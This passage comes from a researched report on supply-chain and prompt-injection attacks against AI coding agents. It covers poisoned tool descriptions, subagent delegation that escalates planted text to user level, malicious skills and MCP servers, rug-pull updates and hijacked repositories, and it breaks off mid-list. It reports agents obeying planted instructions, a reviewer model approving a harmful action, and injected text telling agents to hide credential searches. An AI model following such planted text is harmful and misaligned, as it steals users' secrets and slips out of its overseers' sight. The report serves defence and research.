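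Tool descriptions fit awkwardly into this scheme. A stranger wrote them, but the model needs them to work, so agent software often places them at a high priority level. *MCPTox* put its poisoned descriptions in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the context. Li and colleagues studied 12 agent products and found that most load skill descriptions at the system level. There, a sentence by an unknown skill author nominally outranks the user's own request. Claude Code and Qwen Code load skill descriptions at the user level instead.

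### When agent software raises the level of text

Text can also move up from the tool level to the user level. Many agents can delegate part of a job to a subagent, a second run of the model with a fresh context. The main agent writes the task, but the agent software presents it to the subagent as a user message. If the main agent copied the task from a file or a tool's result, the subagent receives a stranger's words labeled as the user's.

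He and colleagues call this instruction privilege escalation. The escalation is unusual because the agent's permissions stay the same and only the text's influence grows. In one of their cases, a repository contained a request to start a server that would accept commands from anyone on the network. Codex, running GPT-5.5, inspected the server's code and refused. When the main agent instead passed the request to a subagent, the same model started the server.

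They tested six coding agents against 13 harmful goals, such as stealing a service's key or deleting a database. All the attack text came from files in a repository, and each attack had up to ten attempts. With the agents free to act without review, delegation achieved all 13 goals on every product:

| Agent software and model | Goals achieved by text left at the tool level | Success per attempt with delegation |
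|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 13 | 31.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0 of 13 | 100% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7 of 13 | 61.7% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3.7 Max | 1 of 13 | 61.7% |
| Kimi, Kimi 3 | 0 of 13 | 64.9% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 of 13 | 72.5% |

The middle column gives the best result among three known attacks, including one modelled on *MCPTox*. Claude Code's rate is lower with delegation because its main agent sometimes declined to pass the task on. The subagent complied every time it received the task.

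Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code also offer automatic review, in which a second model checks each proposed action against the conversation. Delegation still achieved all 13 goals on all three. In the server case, Codex's reviewer correctly rated the action as high risk, but it had false information about who was asking and allowed the action because "the user explicitly approved this exact action".

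Delegation is one of several routes. An agent can also store a goal that the software repeats to it until the work is done, or schedule a prompt for later. In both cases, the text can return as a user message. He and colleagues tried four such routes across Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, and attacks through all four achieved every goal. Skills are another route. If an agent saves an attacker's text as a skill, the skill's description can load at the system level and its body at the user level.

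He and colleagues also had agents install a custom subagent, whose configuration takes priority over ordinary user messages in later sessions. When the configuration openly described the harmful behaviour, the attack succeeded in 55 of 117 combinations of goal, product and review setting, and Claude Code refused every time. When the harmful code was in a separate script and the configuration only included an instruction to use it, the attack succeeded in all 117.

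These experiments didn't use poisoned tool descriptions, but an MCP server's results enter the agent's context at the same level as the repository files. A formatter could therefore attempt the same attack through the document it returns.

The paper by He and colleagues reports no responses from vendors. Li and colleagues studied 12 products and told the makers of all of them about a related set of weaknesses, in which low-trust text moves to a more trusted or longer-lasting place in the context. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged the findings, and released versions of Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline include mitigations.

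### Better models or stricter software?

One response to tool poisoning is to rely on the models to resist it, and they have improved quickly. The lowest attack success rate in the July study was 0.4%, and in five of the six products that He and colleagues tested, the attacks achieved at most one of the 13 goals until the text changed level. The toolkits added almost no protection, and the choice of toolkit mattered far less than the choice of model. Shaikh and Montaruli found no deliberate defence against poisoned descriptions in any toolkit, and attack success rates were between 23.4% and 26.1% for eight of the eleven toolkits and for the bare interface.

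Several toolkit makers consider this behaviour correct. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all five. LangChain's maintainers replied that their library should pass on exactly what a server provides. Microsoft pointed out that the documentation for its AutoGen toolkit treats MCP servers as trusted. Their position is reasonable for a company that connects only to its own servers, but not for a developer who installs a stranger's formatter from a public registry.

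Relying on the model has other weaknesses. The scenarios in the July study came from published techniques, which the best models may have been trained on. Even if the 0.4% rate held in real use, a poisoned tool with 10,000 users would succeed against about 40 of them. In four of Claude Sonnet 5's ten failures, the model identified the text as a prompt injection but carried out the instruction anyway. A provider can also update a model at any time, which could change how often attacks succeed.

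Software can make some attacks impossible regardless of the model. Pydantic AI, one of the toolkits, doesn't allow two functions to be registered with the same name. Its developers hadn't designed this rule as a defence, but it blocked 14 of the 45 scenarios before they reached the model. Attacks on Pydantic AI succeeded 16.6% of the time. Agent software could also show users the full description of each tool and the full arguments of each call, and ask for approval again if a description changes. Scanning descriptions for suspicious instructions is a weaker defence because it misses many attacks and flags some legitimate tools.

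Complete separation is harder, because the model has to read a tool's description to use it. *Weighing the Envelope* describes a proposal, *TRUSTDESC*, that would replace the author's description with one generated from the tool's code. That could remove a planted rule from a local formatter's description, but it can't work for a remote server whose code only its operator can see.

The case for enforcement in software is strongest where text changes level. A subagent that follows a user message is doing what its developer trained it to do, and more training of the same kind would make it follow such messages more reliably. Only the agent software has a record of where the message came from, and training cannot recover that source if the software discards it. The software could keep the original label when it passes text to a subagent, stores a goal or schedules a task, and show that label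 to the automatic reviewer. The model would still have to be trained to respect the label.

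## How do attackers get people to install a malicious tool?

Attackers get people to install malicious tools mostly with methods they already used on npm and PyPI. They open a free account, give the tool a familiar name, fake its popularity and get it ranked high in search results. Once installed, some of these tools run malware, and others rely on the agent to follow their instructions.

### From publication to execution

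An attacker who has written a malicious Markdown formatter can publish it in minutes, since ClawHub requires only a week-old GitHub account and GitHub doesn't review a repository before it becomes public. According to The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), the security company OX looked at 15,465 indexed MCP servers and found no vetting by marketplaces. Attackers already had most of these advantages with npm and PyPI.

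Attackers can name a malicious tool so that people mistake it for a genuine one. In typosquatting, an attacker registers a name close to that of a popular package, so people who mistype the name may install the attacker's package. PyPI allows only one package per name, so an impostor there has to alter the name slightly. On GitHub, the owner's name is part of the address, so an impostor can reuse a project's exact name under another account. An impostor can also take the name on a registry that the real author never used. SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails* describes an npm package, postmark-mcp, that copied both the name and the code of a genuine project on GitHub.

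Next, the attacker makes the formatter look popular. GitHub users can star a repository to bookmark it or fork it to make their own copy, and GitHub displays both counts. The attacker can raise them with fake accounts. Attackers also use this trick to spread other kinds of software. Check Point Research's *From Stars to Upvotes* describes a group that used inflated stars, forks, ratings and downloads to spread malware disguised as software for predicting the results of online betting games.

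Attackers have applied the same method to an MCP server for the Oura ring, a health tracker. Security Affairs' *SmartLoader hackers clone Oura MCP project to spread StealC malware* describes fake accounts that forked one another's projects to look established. The attackers then published a malicious copy of the server that omitted the original author, and submitted it to public MCP registries. According to the security company Straiker, victims could find the copy through GitHub search, a registry or other people's recommendations. The same malware family appears in Island's *AgentBaiting*, which describes more than 800 malicious repositories posing as skills or MCP servers. These repositories were listed over 600 times in public registries and catalogues, so an attacker who uploads a tool to GitHub may reach several other directories.

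Search probably matters more for agent tools than for packages. Programmers often know the name of the package they want, or get the package automatically because another one requires it. Someone who wants an agent to tidy Markdown is more likely to search by description and choose from the results, so an attacker can give a malicious tool a plausible new name and doesn't need users to mistype the name of a real one.

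The last step is execution. Malicious code in a package usually runs when someone installs the package or when their program loads it. An agent tool can also act through a hook when a session starts, or when someone follows the tool's instructions.

### ClawHavoc: a false prerequisite

At the start of February 2026, researchers found that attackers had used many skills on ClawHub to get people to install malware. *ClawHavoc* (2026), by the security software company Koi, reports an audit of all 2,857 skills then in the registry. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov did the audit with help from an OpenClaw agent and checked each finding. They identified 341 malicious skills, 335 of which appeared to belong to a single campaign.

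Koi describes how the campaign worked:

1. A user finds a skill that seems to do something useful, such as tracking a cryptocurrency wallet or summarising YouTube videos. Its documentation looks professional.
2. A section headed "Prerequisites" states that the skill needs a helper program called openclaw-agent.
3. On Windows, the user downloads the program and runs it. On a Mac, the user copies a command from a web page into the terminal.
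4. The Mac command downloads Atomic Stealer, malware that criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It takes saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and SSH keys. The Windows program records what the user types.

A malicious skill can contain almost no code. *From Automation to Infection* (2026), by VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, examines one such skill, which posed as a Yahoo Finance tool. None of the antivirus programs flagged it, because the malware was on other websites and the skill only directed people there. VirusTotal linked 314 malicious skills to one ClawHub account and traced the Yahoo Finance skill to the same Mac malware file that Koi had found. The two companies were therefore almost certainly looking at the same campaign, and their totals shouldn't be added together.

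Attackers gave far more malicious skills ordinary descriptive names than misspelled ones. Koi counted 111 skills posing as cryptocurrency tools, 57 as YouTube utilities, and 51 as finance or social media tools, compared with 29 whose names resembled ClawHub's own, such as "clawhubb" and "cllawhub". Many of the descriptively named skills were near-identical copies with a few random characters at the end of the name, which gave the attackers more places in search results with almost no extra effort.

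Some of the six malicious skills outside the main campaign worked more like conventional package malware. Two offered a working search of Polymarket, a betting site, but one line among hundreds gave the attacker control of the computer whenever someone used the search. Another posed as a weather tool and sent OpenClaw's credentials file to the attacker.

By 16 February, Koi's count had risen to 824 malicious skills in a registry that had grown to more than 10,700. The Chinese security company Antiy later counted 1,184 malicious packages in ClawHub's upload history. That count can include packages that are no longer available, so it isn't directly comparable with Koi's audits of the registry at a given time. All of these figures count listings, not the people who followed the instructions.

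Attackers were still using the method in May, when Unit 42 found two skills with the same kind of false prerequisite. The skills were for users of TradingView, a site for financial charts, and used a new server to deliver different malware.

### TrojanPony: working copies of popular skills

A careful user might be suspicious of a demand to install an extra program. The TrojanPony campaign, which the security company AIR reported in late November 2026, avoided this by bundling malware with skills that worked. According to Zahn, in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer*, the attacker had been publishing "improved" copies of popular skills and plugins, including ponytail, agents-council and andrej-karpathy-skills, on GitHub since July. The copies did everything the originals did.

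Each copy contained a genuine but renamed updater from the text editor Notepad++. The updater had a valid digital signature, but on startup it loaded a code library from its own folder, where the attacker had put a malicious one. That library configured Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program in Windows, to ignore certain folders. It then installed a trojan called MopsStealer, which survives restarts and can download other modules, including one that steals credentials.

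ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that the skill ponytail-improved ran the updater during installation, while the copy of agents-council ran it each time someone used the skill's main function. A plugin version ran it in a hidden window with administrator rights, which make it easier to interfere with the computer's defences. MopsStealer can also get around the Windows prompt that protects those rights, which is privilege escalation in the older sense.

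The malicious repositories' star counts helped the attacker. *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that five of the repositories had 2,482 stars between them and that AIR's researchers suspected someone had inflated the count.

In November the attacker also began using genuinely popular repositories. The attacker used a stolen GitHub token to add the malware to 20 repositories belonging to one legitimate developer, including a programming tutorial with 3,300 stars. The attacker also added an automated job that sent the repositories' stored credentials to a Telegram chat. A token like the one on the formatter user's laptop would be enough to do this. An attacker who can publish as the real author doesn't need to impersonate them, and users who check the owner's name would find nothing wrong.

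On 26 November AIR counted 487 public repositories that still contained the malware. IT之家 gives the breakdown:

| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---:|
| Forks of the malicious skills | 413 |
| Repositories for a fake PC version of the game Grand Theft Auto VI | 51 |
| Legitimate developer's repositories | 20 |
| Fake AI desktop applications | 3 |

The 487 figure counts repositories, not victims, and 74 of them had nothing to do with skills. It is unclear how many of the other 413, which were forks of the skills, came from real developers. Bots made 50 forks of the fake game and could have forked the skills too. The forks outlasted the attacker's original account, and the directory skills.sh still listed one malicious copy on 29 November.

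### MIOU: fake exchange tools at the top of the search results

The MIOU operation is the clearest example of attackers faking a reputation. The security company Apiiro reported it in November 2026 and found 36 live GitHub repositories, including trading bots and wallet tools. Only two were MCP servers (ThreatRoundup, *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You*, 2026). These two posed as helpers for Lighter and Aster, cryptocurrency exchanges whose traders earn points towards giveaways, and offered to check a user's points and eligibility.

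The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) reports Apiiro's finding that 1,222 of the 1,319 accounts that had starred, forked or posted on the repositories looked like part of a farm created in batches. Apiiro also found that a bot had made 26,407 of the 26,511 recorded code changes, which made the projects look actively maintained. Stars and recent activity, which developers often use to judge a project, were therefore worthless here. Apiiro then ran 54 GitHub searches that a developer might try, and a MIOU repository came first in 18 of them. Because Apiiro chose the searches, that proportion can't be generalized to other searches.

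To run one of the servers, a user had to copy the repository and add the server to the configuration of an agent such as Claude, Cursor or Cline. The next time the agent software started, it launched the server, which began a hidden background task. In Apiiro's test on Windows, the server fetched its malware after about 18 seconds, before the agent had called any tool, so a confirmation prompt for tool calls would not have prevented the download.

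The malware had two parts. One, a previously unknown program called Beretta, stole browser data, wallets and saved passwords. The other monitored the clipboard and, when the user copied a cryptocurrency address to make a payment, replaced it with one of the attackers' 23 addresses. If the user didn't notice, the payment went to the attackers.

Those addresses had received about $49,900 since February, valued at mid-November prices. Apiiro excluded transfers between the attackers' own wallets from that total. It also found that someone had emptied three other wallets within three minutes after they received just enough money to cover transaction fees, which suggests that the attackers had the keys. The $49,900 is for the whole operation, and the two MCP servers may have brought in very little of it. But it is rare evidence that attackers received money, since the ClawHavoc and TrojanPony figures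 cover only published copies.

MIOU used neither npm nor PyPI, so those registries' scanners could not examine it. A developer who installs a tool straight from GitHub gets whatever the repository contains, and the tool's search ranking does not show whether it is safe.

### Skills that misuse an agent's advice and money

Unit 42 also found two ClawHub skills, money-radar and letssendit, that made money for their publishers without installing malware. They were among five malicious skills that remained available between February and May 2026, and OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

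The skill money-radar offered advice on foreign banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges to people in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Before answering any financial question, the agent had to download a list of about 60 products from a website. Each product had a referral link, and the instructions in SKILL.md required the agent always to use it so that the publisher could earn a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time and steer users towards products that paid higher commissions.

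The publisher abuses the user's trust by presenting its own choices as the agent's advice. Users can see whose comparison site they are visiting, but they have little reason to expect a sales pitch from their own agent. Commissions alone are not the abuse, since many honest comparison sites also earn them and a referral link doesn't necessarily cost the user anything.

With letssendit, the publisher used the agents' money. According to Unit 42, the scheme worked as follows:

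1. Agents with the skill sent SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, to a wallet that the operator controlled.
2. When enough agents had joined, the operator bought a new token called SENDIT at its lowest price, before giving any to the agents.
3. The token went on public sale. Outside buyers could mistake the agents' coordinated activity for real interest and push up the price.
4. The operator could then sell at a profit and leave later buyers with the losses.

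This fits the broader definition of a confused deputy, because the operator's text led the agents to spend from wallets that the operator couldn't reach. The scheme also harms outside buyers, who never installed the skill. Unit 42 doesn't report how many agents took part or how much they sent.

### Malware or instructions?

These cases involve two kinds of payload: ordinary malware, and instructions that the agent carries out with its own access. The moment at which the harm starts shows how much each case depends on the model:

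| Tool | What starts the harm | Must a model follow the attacker's text? |
|---|---|---|
| MIOU's MCP servers | The agent software launches the server | No |
| ponytail-improved | The user installs the skill | No |
| ClawHavoc's skills | The user or the agent carries out the false set-up step | Only if the agent does it |
| money-radar | The user asks a financial question | Yes |
| letssendit | The agent joins the token scheme | Yes |

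ClawHavoc combines the two. Its malware was ordinary, but the skill delivered it through written instructions. Koi and VirusTotal describe a user following those instructions, while Unit 42 describes similar text as directing the agent. Either could happen. If the agent follows the instructions, its model might recognise the trick and refuse, but the model can't stop a user from pasting the command into a terminal.

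The thefts of credentials and cryptocurrency in these three campaigns relied on ordinary malware. Attackers can rent a program such as Atomic Stealer, and it works equally well whether the victim's agent uses a weak model or one that resists nearly every planted instruction. The ClawHub cases that used only instructions brought in commissions and pooled investments instead.

Instruction-only theft may still be more common than these reports suggest. Security companies are good at recognising malicious files and the servers they contact, and can link hundreds of listings that share the same files or servers. When an agent follows instructions to send a private document through the user's own email account, there is no malicious file or server to find, and the message may look like one the user asked for.

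The two kinds of payload also need different defences. MIOU's servers ran before the model made any choice, so a better model would not have stopped them, but a sandbox could have kept them away from the user's browser data and clipboard. A sandbox around the letssendit skill's files would achieve little, because the agent makes the payment through its legitimate access to a wallet. Checks on each payment, like ScopeGate's, would be more useful.

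## How can a tool turn malicious after it has been approved?

A tool can change between the time someone reviews it and the time an agent runs it. Even if the developer reads every line of the Markdown formatter and finds nothing wrong before installing it, its author can later release a malicious update, alter the program behind a remote server, or rewrite a web page that the formatter tells the agent to read. Security researchers use the term "rug pull" for a change that makes a tool malicious after someone has reviewed or approved it. Programmers call the underlying flaw "time of check to time of use", because the attacker exploits the interval between the two.

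A tool can turn malicious after approval without any change to its own files. Malicious text can be in the files from the start and stay hidden until a set condition occurs, or an outsider can take over an address that the real author has abandoned. Criminals have used some of these methods, but several of the largest published figures come from security companies that tested the methods on real users with harmless code.

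### A new version

The impostor npm package postmark-mcp let an agent send email through the delivery service Postmark. Its first fifteen versions did only what was advertised, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. The Hacker News (2025) reports that version 1.0.16 came out on 17 September 2025. It added one line of code, which sent a blind copy of every email to the package's author. Koi Security, which discovered the change, lists password resets, invoices and internal memos among the kinds of email exposed.

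A reviewer of any earlier version would have seen a working email tool. The tool still worked after the update, so users had no fault to investigate. The model supplied a recipient and a message, and the server's code added the author's address afterwards, so a confirmation prompt would have shown only the email the user expected. Limiting the server's network access to Postmark would not have stopped the theft, because the copies went out through the same service as the genuine emails.

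ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September, only two days before the malicious version. If that date is right, the fifteen clean versions were a short track record, and Koi's figure of 1,500 downloads a week is also based on very little history, since Koi published its report on 25 September. Some of those downloads were of clean versions. Nobody has published a count of the people whose email the package's author received.

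Skills can change through updates too. Orca Security tested a prominent skills marketplace, which it doesn't name, and found that the update command refreshed every installed skill at once. Users could not review the changes first, update a single skill or keep one at a fixed version. The marketplace scanned each skill when it was first listed, and again only if it became popular.

Orca's researchers published a harmless skill, waited for it to pass the scan, and then added malicious instructions to its repository. They also raised the skill's install count to several thousand with automated requests, which the marketplace accepted without authentication. People who installed the skill received the altered version, while its page still showed the scan result for the original. The researchers' code sent back only each machine's network address and name, which confirmed that it had run on real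 users' computers. The marketplace eventually flagged the skill.

In another test, Orca replaced an approved skill without any action by the skill's author. The marketplace's software let a newly installed skill overwrite an existing one of the same name without a warning. One of Orca's skills contained an instruction for the agent to install a second skill, which overwrote a widely used skill maintained by the marketplace's operator.

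### Cloned skills that were clean at first

A criminal campaign used the same delay in July 2026. Zenity's *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes an attacker who copied the entire repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, including several genuine skills. The attacker published the copy on GitHub under a look-alike name, and the skills appeared on skills.sh. They became malicious about a week later:

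| Date | What happened | Skill files |
|---|---|---|
| 2 July | The attacker copies the repository | Clean |
| 5 July | skills.sh first shows installs of the skills | Clean |
| 6 July | The attacker adds malicious code to the application in the same repository | Clean |
| 11 July | The attacker adds a malicious set-up guide in seven places | Malicious |
| 30 July | The attacker makes the malware run automatically when someone installs the copied application | Malicious |
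| 2 August | Vercel and GitHub remove the skills and repositories | Removed |

On 5 July, a reviewer would have found unchanged copies of legitimate skills. By 6 July, the surrounding repository contained malicious code, but a scan limited to the skill files would still have found nothing. From 11 July, the set-up guide contained instructions for agents to download and run a program from the attacker's server. The program collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, package-registry tokens and other secrets.

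The attacker also exploited the way agents load a skill in stages. The main skill files described ordinary tasks and sent the agent to the set-up guide only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. Other skills in the family referred the agent to the main Paperclip skill, which led to the guide. A skill could therefore lead an agent to the malware without containing the malicious command.

The same attacker uploaded two packages with similar malware to PyPI. Defenders reported the first in under two hours and the second in under one. The skills stayed up for three weeks after they turned malicious, and Zenity noticed them only on 1 August. This suggests that people watch PyPI more closely than skills.sh, though the packages were also easier to catch because they included the malware from the start.

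Zenity reports more than 1.7 million installs across the family but says this is not a count of users. The figure may also count one installation several times. On 11 July, the daily trending list showed 7,800 installs for the leading skill and 46,600 for all six, so the six counts must have been almost equal. Perhaps most people installed the whole set at once, in which case the 1.7 million installs would represent about 300,000 separate installations. Automated requests could also have produced such even numbers. The total includes installs made before 11 July, while the skills were still clean, and an agent that never opened the set-up guide would not have followed its instructions.

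The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* reports that Zenity, a company that sells security for agents, found hundreds of empty packages with reserved names, apparently ready for later attacks. An empty package passes any scan, and its owner can add code at any time.

### A change on a remote server

The operator of a remote server can replace its program without announcing a new version, and the agent goes on using the same address. The user never has a copy of the program, so they can't compare the old and new versions as they could with a local tool, whose updates put new files on their machine. Even if the operator publishes the source code, a reviewer can't easily confirm that the server runs it.

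Voice assistants had this problem years earlier. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Lentzsch and colleagues of 90,194 Amazon Alexa skills, which found weak vetting and changes to skills' back ends after approval. A skill's back end, the program that answers the user's requests, can run on a server that the developer controls, so the developer can change the skill's answers without changing its approved listing.

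The description of an agent's tool can change too. Invariant Labs demonstrated this in April 2025 with a tool that was harmless when the user approved it. After approval, a new description led the agent to send the user's WhatsApp history to an attacker through a separate, trusted WhatsApp server. In *Deadbugz*, Fogel (2026) cites the demonstration as a precedent for an attack that Pillar Security found in August 2026.

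MCP allows such changes for good reasons. A server may gain a new function, or offer different ones after the user logs in. The protocol lets the server notify the agent software that its list of functions has changed, and the software can then fetch the new descriptions. Unless the software also asks the user to approve them, the earlier approval covers text the user has never seen.

### A trigger that waits

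The Deadbugz server, which used the name productivity-suite, offered two working functions, one for formatting text and one for summarising it. The server counted each client's calls, and after the third it began returning different text when the agent software requested its list of functions. The new text instructed the agent to look for SSH keys, cloud credentials and the user's command history, and to hide the search from the user.

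Trying each function once would have shown only a harmless text tool, but a developer who used it for an afternoon would have passed the three-call threshold. The malicious text was in the program all along, so checking the program for changes would have found nothing. Reading the source code would have revealed the problem, because the account behind the server had published the code, including the three-call rule. Fogel connected to the live server, sent only harmless requests and saw the change specified in the source code.

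The attacker tried to spread the server through pull requests, which are proposed changes to someone else's repository. On 10 August, one GitHub account submitted 23 of them in 74 minutes to unrelated AI and developer projects:

- 17 added the remote server to a project's MCP configuration;
- four pointed the configuration to a hidden script on the user's own machine;
- two asked for a listing in a directory.

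When Fogel checked, the projects had merged none of the requests, closed 19 and left four open. Fogel also reports no victims, so Deadbugz is evidence that someone tried this method in public, but not that it worked. The attacker's aim is unclear, since the malicious text included a Bitcoin address but Fogel found no evidence of payments.

Fogel recommends that agent software store a fingerprint of a tool's definitions when the user approves them, and ask for approval again if they change. This would have exposed Deadbugz after the third call. It would not have exposed postmark-mcp if the update didn't change the definitions, because the malicious line was in the server's code.

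### Instructions behind a link

A skill can also send the agent to a web page for further instructions. AIR tested this in June 2026 with a skill named brand-landingpage, which offered to build a landing page with Stitch, Google's design tool. To give the skill credibility, AIR submitted it to a GitHub repository with 156 skills and about 36,000 stars. The maintainers accepted it within days, and it appeared under the repository's star count. AIR also bought an Instagram advertisement aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers, who were unlikely to inspect the files. The Hacker News (2026) describes the campaign.

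Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, traced the skill on GitHub and found no malicious code in the file that reviewers had accepted. The file instructed the agent to treat the Stitch documentation as the "ground truth", install any necessary software that was missing, and not bother the user with the technical details. Hoppe points out that an honest author might write the same instructions for a new and changing product. The only thing wrong was the documentation's address, which resembled the product's name but belonged to AIR.

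At first the link led to Google's real documentation. The scanners AIR tried, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA and the ones that skills.sh uses, marked the skill as safe. They examined the files in the package but not the page that the agent would later read. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced that page with instructions to download and run a script. The reviewed skill file did not change.

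AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. The company counted the messages in which the script sent back users' email addresses, so the figure reflects agents that followed the replaced page and ran the script, not downloads or views of the advertisement. But the number comes from AIR alone, and The Hacker News notes that the company was launching a managed marketplace for skills and promoted it in the same report. The traces Hoppe found confirm that the skill existed and how it got into the repository, but not how many agents ran the script.

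The script only sent the address, though AIR later wrote that it had "seized control" of these agents. A criminal could have put other commands on the same page, but their effect would have depended on each agent's access and on whether its software required approval.

Links of this kind are common. According to SiliconANGLE, AIR found more than 17,800 public add-ons, installed 6.7 million times in total, that took instructions from unverified outside sources. Most could be legitimate, since a skill for a fast-changing product needs current documentation. Anthropic warns in its documentation that skills that fetch external pages are risky because the content can change after a review. Pinning an installation to one exact version would not have stopped AIR's test, since the skill itself never changed.

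### A change of owner

Some directories store no copy of the skills they list. Installing a skill from skills.sh, for example, downloads it from the author's GitHub repository. If the author renames their GitHub account, GitHub redirects the old address to the new one, but a stranger can register the old account name and create a repository with the same name as the original. The directory's entry, unchanged since the review, then leads to the stranger's files. GitHub prevents this only for repositories that pass a certain number of downloads, by retiring their names.

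In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) looked for this weakness in 238,180 skills and found 121 that depended on seven repositories open to takeover. To test each repository, they registered the abandoned account name and checked whether GitHub would accept the old repository name, but stopped before creating the repository so that the existing redirect would still work. They still hold the account names, which keeps attackers from using them. The skills were vulnerable, but the researchers didn't hijack them and don't report that anyone else had.

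Most of the vulnerable skills on skills.sh had few users. The median skill had 25 downloads and the most popular had 2,032. The true number of vulnerable skills is probably higher, because Holzbauer and colleagues tested only repositories with at least five stars. They had to do each test by hand because GitHub account registration can't be automated.

AIR gives much larger figures for a project it calls SkillJacking. It says that 925 skills "were hijacked" through the repositories behind them, affecting 134,000 agents, but its short summary doesn't say who hijacked them. *Partnering with Air*, an announcement by Sequoia Capital, one of the company's investors, says that AIR did, by registering dead links that the skills were still using. The takeovers were real, but they were a demonstration rather than a criminal campaign.

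The two accounts differ on what AIR took over. AIR refers to the skills' repositories, and control of those would have let it replace the skills themselves. Sequoia refers to links from which the skills pulled "dependencies and prompts", and taking over those would have left the skill files unchanged, as in the brand-landingpage test. The accounts also leave the 134,000 figure unclear. Sequoia describes these as agents that had installed the skills, but an installed skill may sit unused for months. Unlike the 26,000 in the earlier test, the figure is not evidence that any agent ran something AIR had supplied.

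Holzbauer and colleagues advised the affected directories to distribute their own copies of skills, as ClawHub does, so that nobody could redirect an installation through a renamed GitHub account. But the copies would still contain any dead links in the skills' text, and anyone who registered one of those addresses could supply the agent's next instructions.

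## What changes when the agent itself chooses what to install?

In most of the cases so far, a person picked the tool. But a developer can also ask the agent to clean up some documentation and let it choose the tools. The agent may decide that it needs a Markdown formatter, pick a package name and run the install command. An attacker then has to influence the agent's choice rather than the developer's.

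Agents already install a lot of software. Bloom, a security company that studied agents at dozens of organisations, found that they install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and up to 350 on a developer's machine, excluding dependencies (Adebayo, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*). The article also reports two to three direct installs a day on developer machines, which is fewer than 100 a month. The two figures are consistent only if the daily rate is per agent, which is possible because a developer's machine can run five or more agents.

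### Where the name comes from

An agent can recall a package's name from its training data, which may be years old. It can also search for a package, but attackers can get malicious tools ranked high in the results, as the MIOU operation did on GitHub.

The agent can also get the name from the repository it is working on. Set-up instructions go out of date, and strangers can propose changes to a repository, as the Deadbugz attacker did. An installed tool can also contain an instruction to install another, as one of Orca's test skills did.

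A developer who reads a package's name before installing it might notice that "clawhubb" is misspelled, or remember that the company already uses a different formatter. People often miss such things, which is why typosquatting works, but reading the name at least gives them a chance to object. *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (Coker, 2026) reports that Google's threat researchers think faster development with AI has probably reduced scrutiny of third-party packages.

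### Package names that models invent

Language models sometimes produce plausible names for packages that don't exist. In slopsquatting, an attacker registers such a name and publishes malicious code under it. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) points out that this can affect both developers who follow an agent's suggestion and agents that install packages themselves.

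The attack works only if models invent the same name repeatedly. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen and colleagues, 2024), the best-known early study, had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The study found 205,474 different invented names. The researchers also reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. In 43% of cases, the name came back every time. An attacker could therefore find names worth registering by asking a model ordinary programming questions.

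Those rates are out of date, because the models are several generations old and in the main test they wrote code without looking anything up. A current agent can query the registry before installing a package, but this catches an invented name only if nobody has registered it. Once an attacker has published a package under that name, the query returns a real package with a description and a version number.

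### MCPhantom: servers that nobody will patch

A name from training data can also be real but out of date. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) describes research that Glow Labs, part of a security company, published in November. Glow examined transcripts of real coding sessions and found agents installing deprecated MCP servers, which people should no longer use. It calls this pattern MCPhantom.

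In one session, a user asked for a GitHub MCP server. GitHub maintains its own, but the agent chose an old example server from Anthropic. That server's repository carries a notice that it will no longer receive security updates. Glow found the same pattern in Claude Code, Cursor, Codex CLI, Claude Cowork and Claude chat, with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

Glow studied only sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested a deprecated server. In 98% of them, the model appeared to have supplied the old package name from its training data. In the other 2%, the user had asked for the old package by name. Because of how the sessions were selected, these percentages don't show how often agents choose deprecated servers.

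Glow found four high-severity vulnerabilities in the old servers. The worst is in a server that lets an agent control a web browser through a program called Puppeteer. A prompt injection can make the agent use this server to start any program on the computer instead of the browser. The agent software allows this because the developer has already approved the browsing tool. The maintainers closed Glow's report as out of scope because they had archived the server in May 2025. Glow has seen no attacks that use the flaw.

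The deprecated packages that Glow counted have had more than 17.3 million npm downloads since July 2025. Five of them are among npm's 100 most popular MCP packages. The download total includes downloads by automated builds and by people who chose the packages deliberately, so it doesn't measure agents' mistakes.

Companies may not know they have these servers. Agents often start them with npx, a command that downloads and runs an npm package without adding it to the project's list of dependencies. Software that checks this list for vulnerable packages therefore misses them. The four flaws also have no entries in the CVE catalogue, so searching it wouldn't reveal them. To security software on the computer, the installation looks like routine activity by a trusted program.

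### The Mandiant intrusion

In September 2026 Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reported an attack on an unnamed company that sells online software. The Hacker News' *Attacker Hijacks AI Coding Assistant Session, Spreads Shai-Hulud Across About 100 Repositories* (2026) describes what happened:

1. The attacker took over a developer's active session with an AI coding assistant.
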